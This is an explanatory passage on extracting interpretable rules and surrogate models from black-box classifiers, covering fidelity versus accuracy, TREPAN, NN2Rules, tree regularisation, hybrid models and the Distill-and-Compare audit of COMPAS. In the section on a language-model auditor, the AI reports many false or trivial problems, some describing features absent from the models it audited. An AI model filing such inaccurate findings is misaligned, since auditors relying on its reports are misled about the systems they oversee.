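TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six tasks and more accurate than ID2-of-3+'s on five. Their lead over both programs was statistically significant on protein coding, heart disease and telephone faults. ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate on word stress, which Craven attributes largely to the size limit on TREPAN's trees. The extracted trees were less accurate than the network on every task.

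The sizes are harder to compare, because one M-of-N test can contain many conditions:

| Task | C4.5 tests | TREPAN tests | Conditions in TREPAN's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 153.3 | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 15.5 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Stress in English words | 87.8 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Gene starts | 7.0 | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 35.0 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Party from voting record | 11.2 | 11.5 | 29.7 |

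Each C4.5 test has a single condition. Craven argues that TREPAN's trees are generally as easy to understand as those of the other programs. This is plausible for protein coding, where TREPAN used fewer than half as many conditions as C4.5, but not for gene starts, where it used fifteen times as many.

Four of these tasks also appear in the earlier paper by Craven and Shavlik, with the same network accuracies. There, TREPAN used at least 1,000 labelled inputs per split and at most 15 tests per tree. In the thesis, the limits were 10,000 and 31:

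| Task | Fidelity, paper | Fidelity, thesis | Accuracy, paper | Accuracy, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Heart disease | 94.1 | 96.0 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| Gene starts | 85.7 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| Party from voting record | 95.9 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

Fidelity rose on all four tasks and accuracy on three. Craven also improved how TREPAN generates inputs and searches for tests, so the extra queries and larger trees may not account for all of the gains.

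Gene starts had the largest gain in fidelity, but accuracy fell slightly. This follows from the formula accuracy = a − d + 2u, which applies because there are only two possible answers. In the paper, the trees corrected the network on about 5.65% of cases and added mistakes on 8.65%. In the thesis, the figures were 3.85% and 7.05%. Following the network more closely removed 1.6 percentage points of new mistakes but also 1.8 points of corrections. On heart disease, it removed 1.65 points of new mistakes and only 0.25 points of corrections, so accuracy rose.

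### When extra rules add little

On one problem, larger trees barely improved fidelity. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that other researchers had trained to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and asked only whether the rate would rise or fall the next day. The first test in the tree already brought fidelity to nearly 80%.

The final tree had only five tests, but it was right on 60.6% of the 216 test days, compared with 61.6% for the network and 52.8% for C4.5. The tree and the network disagreed on roughly 43 days, and the network was right on only about two more of them than the tree. Craven attributes this to the network's many predictions close to zero, whose direction often flipped between "up" and "down". The tree matched the network on the large predicted moves but missed many of the small ones, where the network's accuracy was close to chance. The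 test period was too short for any of the differences in accuracy to be statistically significant, but simulated trading on the tree's predictions earned about as much as trading on the network's.

*Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth of extracted trees from one level to five, which allows up to 32 rules. The black boxes were logistic regressions with thousands of inputs, such as the words in a post or the Facebook pages a person had liked. Fidelity generally rose with depth, but on two of the nine datasets it stayed nearly flat. In one of these, a collection of news posts, only 4% were on the topic of interest, so a rule that always predicted "no" would already have matched most of the black box's predictions.

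Changing the inputs available to the rules often worked better than adding depth. Ramon and colleagues built rules from groups of related words or pages, which they call metafeatures. When predicting which Flickr photographs would be popular, trees using the original inputs had fidelity and accuracy of 63.2% each. Trees using metafeatures, with the same depth limit, had 83.7% fidelity and 79.7% accuracy. A single word or photograph tag applies to very few cases, so even a tree with 32 rules can do little to distinguish among the rest.

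One of the nine datasets, from the dating site Libimseti, should be left out of any comparison of fidelity with accuracy. For one type of metafeature, Ramon and colleagues report a fidelity of 93.12% and an accuracy of 99.63%, from a black box with an accuracy of 82.71%. The two scores add up to 192.75%, but if all three figures refer to the same cases, the sum can't exceed 100% plus the black box's accuracy, or 182.71%. With the main type of metafeature, fidelity and accuracy moved in the same direction on each of the other eight datasets. On average, fidelity rose by 4.6 percentage points and accuracy by 3.5. With a second type, accuracy fell slightly on two datasets even though fidelity rose. These rules were far from exact copies of the black box, and most of the improvement came from removing ordinary mistakes.

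### Active sampling at each leaf

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also generate inputs for each part of the tree. TREPAN treats the inputs at a node as independent, whereas Bastani and colleagues model the training data as a mixture of groups, each with its own bell curve for every input. The mixture can represent links between inputs even though they are independent within each group. For example, one group might contain young patients with low blood pressure and another older patients with high blood pressure.

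To generate an input for a leaf, the algorithm first works out how likely each group is to produce an input that belongs there. If the leaf requires each input i to lie between sᵢ and tᵢ, the weight of group j is proportional to:

```
φⱼ · ∏ᵢ [ Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) ]
```

Here φⱼ is the group's share of the data, μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of input i in that group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each bracket is the probability that one input falls within its limits. The algorithm picks a group using these weights and draws each input's value from that group's normal distribution, cut off at the limits.

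Every input it draws therefore reaches the leaf. An older method, born-again trees, generates inputs from the whole population and discards those that don't reach the leaf. If one input in 1,000 reaches a leaf, collecting 1,000 inputs there takes about a million draws, so the deeper parts of a born-again tree end up with little data.

Bastani and colleagues compared the fidelity of their trees with that of trees from CART, a standard tree-growing program. On the classification tasks they used the F1 score, measured against the black box's answers:

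| Dataset | Black box | Active sampling | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

Active sampling also had lower error on all four regression problems, by 8% to 38%. The largest gain in the table, 0.082, was on prostate cancer, which had only 97 patients. We would expect this if the extra queries make up for a lack of data, but the gain was only 0.022 for the neural network trained on the same patients.

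The trees also became more consistent. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and counted how often corresponding nodes had the same test. With 2,000 samples per node, 52% matched, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%.

As the number of samples grows, the extracted tree provably converges to the tree that the same procedure would grow with unlimited data. The proof assumes some conditions on the distribution of inputs and that no two splits are exactly tied for best. It does not show how close that tree is to the black box. In the slanted-line example, unlimited queries would place each step perfectly, but the steps would still not form a straight line.

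These comparisons measure only fidelity, so they don't show that the trees predict real outcomes better. The random forest for diabetes risk had an F1 score of 0.24 against the true outcomes, and a perfect copy of it would predict just as poorly.

### Queries near the decision boundary

One can also search for the decision boundary, where the black box's answer changes, instead of sampling a whole region. *NN2Rules* describes an earlier method, HypInv, that does this for neural networks. HypInv starts from a training case and follows the gradient, the direction in which the network's output changes fastest, until it reaches the boundary. It then approximates the boundary there with a flat surface, which gives a condition for a rule.

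Queries near the boundary can be very efficient. Suppose a black box refuses a loan at an income of £30,000 and approves it at £34,000, with a single cut-off somewhere between. Querying the midpoint and then repeatedly halving the remaining interval finds the cut-off to within £1 after 12 queries. Getting equally close by querying random incomes in the same range would take roughly 8,000 queries.

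Querying near the boundary may improve accuracy much less than fidelity. If the black box gives good probabilities, the cases near its boundary are close to coin tosses, so rules that disagree with it there lose little accuracy. The exchange-rate tree, for example, lost a lot of fidelity on doubtful days but almost no accuracy. Someone replacing a black box therefore has less to gain from boundary queries than an auditor, who may need to know the exact cut-off that decides whether an applicant gets a loan.

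Boundary queries also change the mix of cases used to learn the rules. If half the training inputs lie near the boundary but only 5% of real cases do, the learning program may use up most of its rules there.

### Queries unlike any real case

Generated inputs can also be unrealistic. A program that draws age and height independently will produce some three-year-olds who are 1.8 metres tall. The black box will label such a child, but its training data contained no similar case against which to check the label.

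Rules can become much more faithful on inputs like these while hardly changing on real ones. Suppose a black box answers "yes" when at least two of three yes/no inputs are on. Each input is on half the time. In real data, x1 and x2 agree in 99% of cases, while x3 is independent of both. A program that draws all three independently will see x1 and x2 agree only half the time:

| Rule | Fidelity on generated inputs | Fidelity on real cases |
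|---|---|---|
| x1 | 75% | 99.5% |
| At least 2 of x1, x2, x3 | 100% | 100% |

The longer rule gains 25 percentage points of fidelity on the generated inputs but only half a point on real cases. It gives the same answer as "x1" on 99.5% of real cases, so the two rules' accuracy there can't differ by more than half a point either. If the size limit allowed only a few conditions, the longer rule could use up conditions that would be more useful for describing another part of the black box.

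TREPAN reduces this problem by modelling inputs separately at different nodes. After a split on age, it can generate heights for each age group from that group's training cases. Craven also suggests using real, unlabelled inputs when they are plentiful, as in molecular biology, which has far more DNA sequences than labelled examples. He accepts that sampling evenly from the whole input space makes sense if the goal is equally high fidelity everywhere.

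An auditor may still want to query the model on unusual inputs. Two features that almost always agree in one hospital may often differ in another, where the model's answers on those inputs would affect many patients. The auditor should report fidelity on these inputs separately, because a single average would depend on how many of them the program happened to generate.

### Exact extraction with NN2Rules

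Someone who can see a network's weights may not need to sample inputs. *NN2Rules* works on networks with ReLU hidden units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit's output is linear in the inputs within certain regions, and the method describes each region with a rule.

Its worked example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour, red or yellow, and its size, small, medium or big. There are two hidden units:

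```
n1 = max(0, 4·red + 1·yellow + 1·small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)
n2 = max(0, 3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)
ripe if n1 + n2 − 1 ≥ 0
```

A tomato has exactly one colour and one size. For a yellow tomato, both units give 0 whatever the size, so the last line comes to −1 and the answer is "not ripe". A small red tomato also gives 0 and 0. A medium or big red tomato gives 1 and 1, and the last line comes to 1. The extracted rules are therefore:

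```
if red and medium   then ripe
if red and big      then ripe
otherwise           not ripe
```

For a larger network, NN2Rules does this layer by layer. It finds the combinations of input values that switch each first-layer unit on or off, and records the linear formula that applies in each case. For each unit in the next layer, it combines the conditions of the units that feed into that unit, adds up their formulas, and works out when the total is positive. The inputs must be categorical, so numbers such as age must be grouped into ranges before the network is trained. This makes an exact list possible, because there are finitely many combinations of inputs.

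The researchers applied the method to four datasets, using networks with two small hidden layers of six and three units. Even so, some of the full lists were enormous, so they also tried keeping only the rules that matched at least one training case:

| Dataset | Rules, full list | Rules, short list | Fidelity, short list | Accuracy, full list and network | Accuracy, short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
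| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Car acceptability | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 96.2% | 94.2% |

The full lists have a fidelity of 100%, so they have the same accuracy as the network. On the income data, the full list has about seven times as many rules as there are distinct "yes" cases in the training data. It reproduces the network exactly but is too long to serve as a readable explanation.

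Dropping rules that matched no training case had little effect on overall accuracy, and raised it slightly on contraception. But those rules mattered more on the cases the network got wrong, where the short lists agreed with the network 98.2% of the time on income, 93.3% on contraception, 53.1% on nursery admission and 53.8% on cars. The nursery list lost only 38 of its 280 rules, yet it no longer matched the network on nearly half of its test errors. The figures for nursery and cars appear to rest on only about 32 and 13 errors, so they are imprecise.

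*NN2Rules* argues that methods which learn from training data are poorly suited to explaining a network's errors, because many errors come from patterns that the data don't represent well enough to learn. The full lists support this because they reproduce every error, but the short lists support it less consistently. On nursery admission, a tree trained on the network's labels reproduced 87.5% of the errors, far more than the short list did. An auditor who needs a shorter list would do better to choose which rules to keep using the errors as well as the training cases.

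### Black boxes that no short list can copy

Some black boxes can't be approximated by any short set of rules. Suppose one outputs "yes" when an odd number of its n yes/no inputs are on, and all combinations are equally common. If a branch of a decision tree leaves any input untested, exactly half the cases on it are "yes", so either prediction is right half the time. A tree that leaves an input untested on every branch therefore has a fidelity of 50%. An exact tree needs 2ⁿ leaves, which is more than a million for 20 inputs, and extra queries don't help.

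How easily rules can copy a black box depends on the population of inputs. If 19 of its 20 inputs are all off in 99% of cases, the output in those cases depends only on the remaining input, so a single condition on that input has a fidelity of at least 99%. The number of rules needed also depends on their form. A black box that outputs "yes" when at least 5 of 9 inputs are on takes 126 ordinary if-then rules to describe, one for every group of five inputs, but only one M-of-N test.

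Even when short exact rules exist, finding them can be very hard. A network of simple on/off units can represent any logical formula, since single units can compute "and", "or" and "not". If no input makes the formula true, the shortest exact description of the network is "always no". A program that always found the shortest exact rules could therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether a given formula can be true. This problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves all large cases of it quickly. Craven faced the same problem when generating inputs for TREPAN, so he doesn't allow a feature to appear in two M-of-N tests on the same path. Otherwise, finding an input that passes all the tests could mean solving a satisfiability problem.

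Suppose a black box has 30 yes/no inputs and answers "no" to every combination except one. An auditor who can only query it and has no other clues might have to try nearly all of the more than one billion combinations to find the exception.

High fidelity on typical cases is much easier to establish. If the rules and the black box agree on all 3,000 of a random sample of real cases, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one in 1,000 such cases. This is enough for someone who wants to replace the black box with rules of nearly the same accuracy, but not for an auditor worried about a rare, dangerous answer.

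### A language model that chooses its own queries

Knowledge of the subject can help an auditor decide which cases to query. In the audit by Liu and Yang, GPT-6 Astra received a description of each model's 25 inputs and a tool that returned the model's predictions, but no patient records, so it had to invent every patient it queried. A typical run took 16 minutes and used 12 calls to the tool, each of which could cover many patients.

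The models predicted either death, or death or dependency, within six months of a stroke. Liu and Yang trained them on 11,749 patients from the International Stroke Trial and kept 7,686 later patients for testing. They planted three kinds of flaw:

- The model gave too low a risk to a subgroup of patients.
- The effect of a known risk factor was reversed.
- The risk jumped suddenly at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before joining the trial.

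Each model went through three separate audits. The language model was not told which models had flaws, and Liu and Yang set the rules for judging its answers before the first run.

For comparison, a human analyst's surrogate used a standard statistical formula fitted to each model's outputs for the real training patients. On the test patients, the language model's surrogates were closer to the models:

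| Measure | Language model | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Average R² | 0.976 | 0.959 |
| Average R² for neural networks | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| Average difference in log-odds | 0.126 | 0.186 |
| Terms in the formula | 128 (median) | 42 |

A difference of 0.126 in log-odds changes a predicted risk by at most about three percentage points. The language model's surrogate had a higher R² than the analyst's for 28 of the 32 models. The language model queried only invented patients, yet its surrogates reached high fidelity on real ones. But its formulas were about three times as long as the analyst's, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of well-chosen queries from the benefit of extra terms. Liu and Yang point out that a clinician couldn't take in such a formula at a glance.

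Letting the language model read the weights made little difference. For the two clean neural networks, the average R² was 0.951 when it could read the weights and 0.947 when it could only query the networks.

The language model missed the planted flaw in only three of the 72 runs on flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, the weakest of the effects they reversed. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 flaws found out of 24. One of the flaws it found changed the predictions for only about 1% of patients, those who were unconscious when they joined the trial. Random queries would rarely have included such patients, but anyone who knows about strokes would think to check them.

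It also reported many false or trivial problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these were real but small features of the model, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. A program can sort the reports without true labels by testing each one with further queries.

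## Changing the model or the set-up when both are needed

For a given black box, no choice of labels, queries or rule length changes the limit on the sum of fidelity and accuracy. Someone who needs more of both can instead retrain the black box so that short rules can copy it, let rules decide some cases and pass the rest to the black box, or fit two readable models, one to the black box and one to the true outcomes. Retraining requires control of the black box, and dividing the cases requires control of how decisions are made. Fitting two models requires only a record of inputs, black-box outputs and outcomes.

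### What retraining can and cannot achieve

Very different models often predict equally well on the same data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* calls this the Rashomon effect, a term it takes from the statistician Leo Breiman, and points out that one can then choose among the models for another property without losing accuracy. That property could be how easy the model is to copy. In the slanted-line example, short rules copied the black box badly because they could follow its boundary only in steps. If a boundary with five steps fits the data just as well, a training method designed to favor such boundaries can find it, and five rules will then copy the resulting black box exactly.

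The earlier limit on how far two models' accuracies can differ puts a ceiling on what this can achieve. If the best rules of the allowed length are right on 80% of cases and the black box is right on 90%, fidelity can't exceed 90%. In general:

```
fidelity ≤ 1 − (black box's accuracy − accuracy of the best rules allowed)
```

Below this ceiling, retraining may raise fidelity without lowering accuracy. Above it, each extra percentage point of fidelity reduces the black box's accuracy lead over the rules by at least a point, and that lead is usually the reason for using a black box.

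### Tree regularisation

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, train neural networks with a penalty for needing a large tree to describe them. If W stands for the network's weights, training minimises:

```
(prediction loss on the true labels) + λ · Ω(W)
```

One computes Ω(W) by running the network on a set of training inputs, growing and pruning a decision tree that reproduces its yes/no answers, and counting how many tests an average input passes through in the tree. The training objective adds λ to the network's loss for each of these tests. Suppose one network has a loss of 100 and a tree with an average path of 20 tests, while another has a loss of 103 and an average path of 8. The second network has the lower total when λ is above 0.25.

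Networks learn by gradient descent, which needs to know how a tiny change in the weights would change the penalty. A tree changes in jumps, so Ω(W) gives no such guidance. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train the main network on its prediction loss plus the estimated path length.
2. For weights that the network has recently passed through, grow the actual trees and record their path lengths.
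3. Retrain the estimator on these pairs, along with pairs from random weights and from networks trained without the penalty.
4. Return to the first step with the improved estimator.

The extra computing time is small. On a speech dataset, a pass through the data took 2,116 seconds with a standard penalty and 3,977 seconds when it included retraining the estimator. Wu and colleagues retrained it only once every 25 passes, so the average pass took 2,191 seconds.

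They tested the method on speech and on the medical records of patients with sepsis or HIV. Among networks that a small tree could describe, those trained with the new penalty predicted better than those trained with standard penalties. On the sepsis data, where the trees had average paths of 2 to 10 tests, the gain in area under the ROC curve was 0.05 to 0.1. These scores measure the accuracy of the networks, which the trees only approximate.

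Over twelve prediction tasks, the trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. The table of these scores doesn't include networks trained without the penalty, so it doesn't show how much the penalty raised fidelity. The penalty rewards short trees rather than rewarding fidelity directly, and a short tree can still be a poor copy of its network.

A sepsis specialist found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible because it tested measures of breathing. But the tree for deaths in hospital surprised the specialist by giving a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to others who had it. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. However, fidelity on that task was 81%, the lowest of the twelve, so the network may not make the same odd predictions as the tree. The obvious next step would be to query the network about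 such patients.

In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu and Parbhoo (2019) extend the method to networks that no single small tree describes well. They divide the inputs into regions that people can understand and encourage the network to resemble a small tree within each region.

### Training the network and the rules together

Nanfack, Temple and Frénay (2021), in *Global Explanations with Decision Rules*, object that people have to supply such regions in advance. They learn the regions and the network together instead. Each rule is a box that sets a lower and an upper limit on every input. The boxes have slightly blurred edges, so that gradient descent can move them, and together they give a probability for each answer. The network then minimises:

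```
λ · (error on the true labels)
  + (1 − λ) · (distance between the boxes' probabilities and the network's)
```

This resembles the weighted goal for training rules, except that here the weight acts on the black box. Training alternates between the two models:

1. Draw invented cases from the boxes, ten times as many as there are training cases, and use them to measure the distance.
2. Train the network on the combined loss for one pass through the data.
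3. Relabel the training cases with the network's answers.
4. Refit the boxes to the new labels, and repeat until both models settle.

The method recalculates λ during training to find a change to the weights that improves both terms. When the two terms require exactly opposite changes, these cancel out and the network stops changing. The user doesn't have to tune λ, but also doesn't decide how much accuracy to give up.

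Nanfack and colleagues finally grew an ordinary decision tree on the trained network's answers. They did the same for a network trained in the usual way ("before" in the table) and also fitted a tree directly to the data. The figures are average percentages over ten repetitions:

| Dataset | Network accuracy, before | after | Tree fidelity, before | after | Tree accuracy, before | after | Direct tree accuracy |
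|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 91.0 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| German credit | 74.8 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 81.5 | 69.2 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Ionosphere | 90.6 | 91.0 | 87.3 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
| Gamma | 82.8 | 80.6 | 93.3 | 95.6 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Pima diabetes | 75.4 | 73.1 | 88.4 | 92.0 | 72.4 | 71.9 | 72.0 |
| Waveform | 86.2 | 86.0 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 75.2 |
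| Wine | 97.5 | 96.9 | 89.2 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 88.9 | 87.8 |

Fidelity rose on every dataset, by an average of 1.9 percentage points, while the networks' accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points. The results varied enough between repetitions that only the fidelity gains on German credit, Gamma and Pima diabetes are clearly more than noise. On two of those three datasets, the network lost more than two points of accuracy.

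The extracted trees became less accurate on five datasets and more accurate on two. Joint training brings the network closer to what rules can express, so the rules describe the network better but do not necessarily predict real outcomes more accurately.

The last column of the table is the least favourable to the method. On Gamma, the jointly trained network was right on 80.6% of cases and the tree fitted directly to the data on 82.7%, so a user would have done better with the tree, which needs no separate explanation. On Waveform, the network was worth having because it was about ten points more accurate than any of the trees, but joint training raised fidelity by only 0.6 points. If 77% is about the best accuracy such trees can reach on Waveform, none of them could have a fidelity above about 91% to a network with 86% accuracy.

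*Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025) trains a complex model and its surrogate together to reduce both the complex model's prediction error and the gap between the two models. Fidelity improved over the baselines, but the complex model still lost some accuracy.

Training for imitability suits an organisation that builds its own model, intends to keep it and wants to show rules beside its outputs, like the hospital in the earlier example. The main objection is that it changes the model it was supposed to explain. If a model is already in use, rules extracted from a retrained version don't explain the original model's decisions to a patient or a borrower, and an auditor who studied them would be assessing the retrained model instead of the one that made those decisions.

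Even the owner should check the result on unfamiliar cases, because a network that is easy to copy on the inputs used for measurement can still be complicated elsewhere. Wu and colleagues measure the tree's size on training inputs, and Nanfack and colleagues measure the distance on cases drawn from the boxes.

### Letting rules decide some of the cases

Short rules are often good enough for the easy cases and poor on the rest. Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, use this to build a system in which both models make decisions:

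```
if the case fits a rule for "yes"        then yes
else if the case fits a rule for "no"    then no
else                                     use the black box's answer
```

The system's transparency is the share of cases that the rules decide. It is 0 for a black box alone and 1 for rules alone.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications, and the rules decide 600 of them. On those 600, the rules are right 93% of the time and the black box would have been right 94% of the time. On the other 400, the black box is right 80% of the time. The hybrid gets 558 + 320 = 878 cases right, and the black box alone would have got 564 + 320 = 884. The lender can therefore give the exact reason for 60% of its decisions at a cost of 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. If t is the share that the rules decide, the general formula is:

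```
hybrid accuracy = black box's accuracy
                  + t · (rules' accuracy − black box's accuracy, both on the cases the rules decide)
```

Fidelity doesn't appear in the formula. With two possible answers, the rules in this example could agree with the black box on anything from 87% to 99% of the 600 cases without changing the hybrid's accuracy. The rules made the decisions in these cases, so they can't misrepresent how those decisions were made. Fidelity matters again if the lender also wants to explain the other 400 cases, for which Wang and Lin suggest using a separate explanation method.

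To find the rules, Wang and Lin minimise a score with three parts:

```
(hybrid's error rate) + c · (number of conditions in the rules) − s · (share decided by rules)
```

With s = 0.02, moving another 10% of cases to the rules justifies up to 0.2 percentage points of extra error. The search starts with no rules and adds or removes one at a time. If the black box gets a training case wrong, the search may add a rule that covers the case and gives the right answer. The search sometimes accepts a change for the worse, less and less often as it goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck early. It uses only the inputs, the true labels and the black box's outputs, so it works with a black box that is already in use and whose owner won't reveal how it works.

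By varying c and s, Wang and Lin obtained many hybrids for each dataset and plotted their accuracy against the share that the rules decided. These are some of the points on or at the ends of the curves:

| Prediction | Black box alone | Hybrid | Best single tree or rule model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 85.6% | 85.0%, with rules deciding 71.6% | 85.0% |
| Juvenile delinquency | 90.4% | 90.6%, with rules deciding 80.0% | 88.6% |
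| Accepting a coupon | 77.4% | steady fall as the share rises | 67.8% |
| Police frisking someone they stop | 70.2% | steady fall as the share rises | 67.9% |

The delinquency figures for the hybrid come from its first version, *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019). That hybrid has two rules with seven conditions in total. It classified one or two more people correctly than the black box in a test set of about 800, so it is best to treat the two as equally accurate. Accuracy fell quickly once the rules handled more than about 80% of cases. A hybrid suits this situation because two short rules could take over most cases without losing accuracy, while no small tree could do so for all of them.

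The income result is weaker than it looks, because a C4.5 tree with fewer than 30 leaves matched the hybrid's accuracy while deciding every case. The hybrid's accuracy barely changed until rules decided about half the cases, and it had lost only 0.6 points when they decided 71.6%. Its two rules are much shorter than the tree, with nine conditions in total, so the hybrid would appeal only to someone who finds the tree too long to read.

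Both of its rules also predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income still comes from the black box. If a lender's model had rules that predicted only a low risk of default, everyone refused for high risk would be in the unexplained group. Studies should therefore report the share of cases the rules cover separately for each predicted outcome, and for any groups whose treatment is in question.

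Hybrids suit someone who wants to replace a black box but can find good rules for only some cases. The main objection is that the remaining cases tend to be the difficult ones. In the loan example, 400 applicants would get no readable reason for their decisions, which would also be the least reliable. A hybrid is little help to an auditor, who would still have a black box to examine.

### Comparing a copy of the model with a model of the outcomes

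When the black box's prediction differs from the true outcome, a single set of rules can match only one of them. Two readable models can cover both, with one copying the black box and the other predicting the true outcomes. The places where the two models differ show what the black box may be getting wrong.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed this approach for auditors who can't query the model and have only a file of past cases, each with its risk score and its eventual outcome. They train a mimic model on the scores and an outcome model on the outcomes, using the same cases and the same inputs. Both models have the same additive form:

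```
prediction = constant + h1(age) + h2(prior offences) + h3(sex) + ...
```

Each h is a curve or a set of values that shows how much one input adds to the predicted risk, and further terms can cover pairs of inputs. This form makes the two models easy to compare, because one can, for example, subtract the outcome model's curve for age from the mimic's. Tan and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another. They also rescale the scores where necessary so that both models measure risk on the same scale.

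They first tried the method on two scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula that estimates the chance that someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon by adding 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances. The mimic model recovered those numbers and gave zero points to everything else. The other was a Chicago police score that used eight of the sixteen inputs in the data. The mimic model assigned almost no effect to the eight unused inputs, which included race and sex, although they helped predict the outcome in the outcome model.

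### Separating real differences from sampling noise

Two models trained on a limited sample will differ somewhat by chance. Tan and colleagues therefore repeatedly split the data, retrained both models on each split, and measured how much their curves moved. The 95% confidence interval for a difference at one value of an input is:

```
(mimic − outcome) ± 1.96 · √( Var(mimic) + Var(outcome) − 2·Cov(mimic, outcome) )
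```

The covariance matters because both models learn from the same people, so an unusual sample can shift them in the same direction. Suppose the difference is 0.2, each variance is 0.01 and the covariance is 0.006. The interval is then 0.2 ± 0.18, which excludes zero. An auditor who ignored the covariance would get 0.2 ± 0.28, which includes zero, and would dismiss a difference that is probably real.

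Tan and colleagues then applied the method to COMPAS, the reoffending score in Rudin's example:

- **Prior offences:** the two models agreed over most of the range.
- **Age:** they agreed between 20 and 70. At 18 and 19, COMPAS gave a low risk, while the outcomes suggested that the risk was highest. The models also differed above 70.
- **Race:** COMPAS gave African Americans a higher risk, and white people a lower risk, than the outcomes supported.
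- **Sex:** COMPAS gave women a higher risk, and men a lower risk, than the outcomes supported.

Some of these groups were small. The data covered fewer than 7,000 people, and only 0.5% of them, fewer than 35, were over 70. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes may also be biased, because past discrimination can affect the record of who reoffends.

### Missing inputs

Confidence intervals deal only with sampling noise, and missing inputs were a more serious problem in the COMPAS data. If the score depends on an input that is missing from the data and also helps predict the outcome, both models will tend to make errors on the same people. Tan and colleagues tested for this by correlating the two models' errors. For COMPAS, the correlation was small but clearly above zero, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, it was zero or very close to it.

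The mimic models' poor fidelity supports this explanation. They typically missed the COMPAS score, which runs from 1 to 10, by about 2 points, and random forests did no better than the readable models. Adding 3,000 more people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a lack of cases was not the main problem.

Rudin objected to ProPublica's analysis because a surrogate can use race to reproduce a score that doesn't use race. Comparing a model of the scores with a model of the outcomes partly answers this objection. Suppose a missing input is one unit higher on average in group A than in group B, and nothing else in the data reveals it. If COMPAS adds 0.3 per unit and the outcomes justify 0.3, both models will wrongly attribute 0.3 to group membership, and the difference between them will be zero. If COMPAS adds 0.5, the difference will be 0.2, which will look like an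 effect of race although COMPAS is giving too much weight to the missing input. The score would still overstate the risk for group A, but the remedy would differ from the one needed if COMPAS used race. The race result is therefore evidence about how COMPAS scores compare with outcomes for each group, not evidence that race is one of the inputs.

A difference can also be real without being an avoidable mistake. Tan and colleagues examined loans that the online lender Lending Club issued from 2007 to 2011. In the outcomes, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008 than for later ones, and the lender's scores reflected this change much less. They suggest that Lending Club updated its model slowly. But the outcome model was fitted to data that included defaults during the housing crisis, which Lending Club could not have known about when it set scores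 in 2007.

This approach is best suited to auditing because it requires no queries to the model and no cooperation from its owner, and it can reveal a problem that the auditor didn't think to look for. The main objection is that it shows where the black box departs from the outcomes but not why. One or both of the readable models may be wrong, an input may be missing, or the black box may have been too simple to capture how two inputs work together. Tan and colleagues offer this last explanation as one possible reason for the low COMPAS scores at ages 18 and 19.

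An auditor who prefers rules can make a similar comparison by keeping the rules' conditions fixed and comparing only their answers. Suppose one leaf of a tree contains 400 held-out loan applicants. The black box predicts default for 120 of them, and 88 actually default, so it overstates the default rate by 8 percentage points. If it wrongly predicted default for 62 people and missed 30 who did default, the 95% interval for the overstatement is about 3 to 13 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An auditor who checks ten leaves this way has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if the black box is right on average in all of them, so the intervals should be wider when comparing many leaves.

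## Extracting rules from agents that act over time

When a program drives a car or plays a game, each action changes the situations it will face later, whereas a credit model's answer for one applicant has no effect on who applies next. Researchers call a program that acts over time an agent, and the situation at a given step a state. The agent's policy is its way of choosing an action in each state.

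In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy by trial and error. After each action, it receives a numerical reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, often with later rewards counting for less, and the expected return is the average return over many runs. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.
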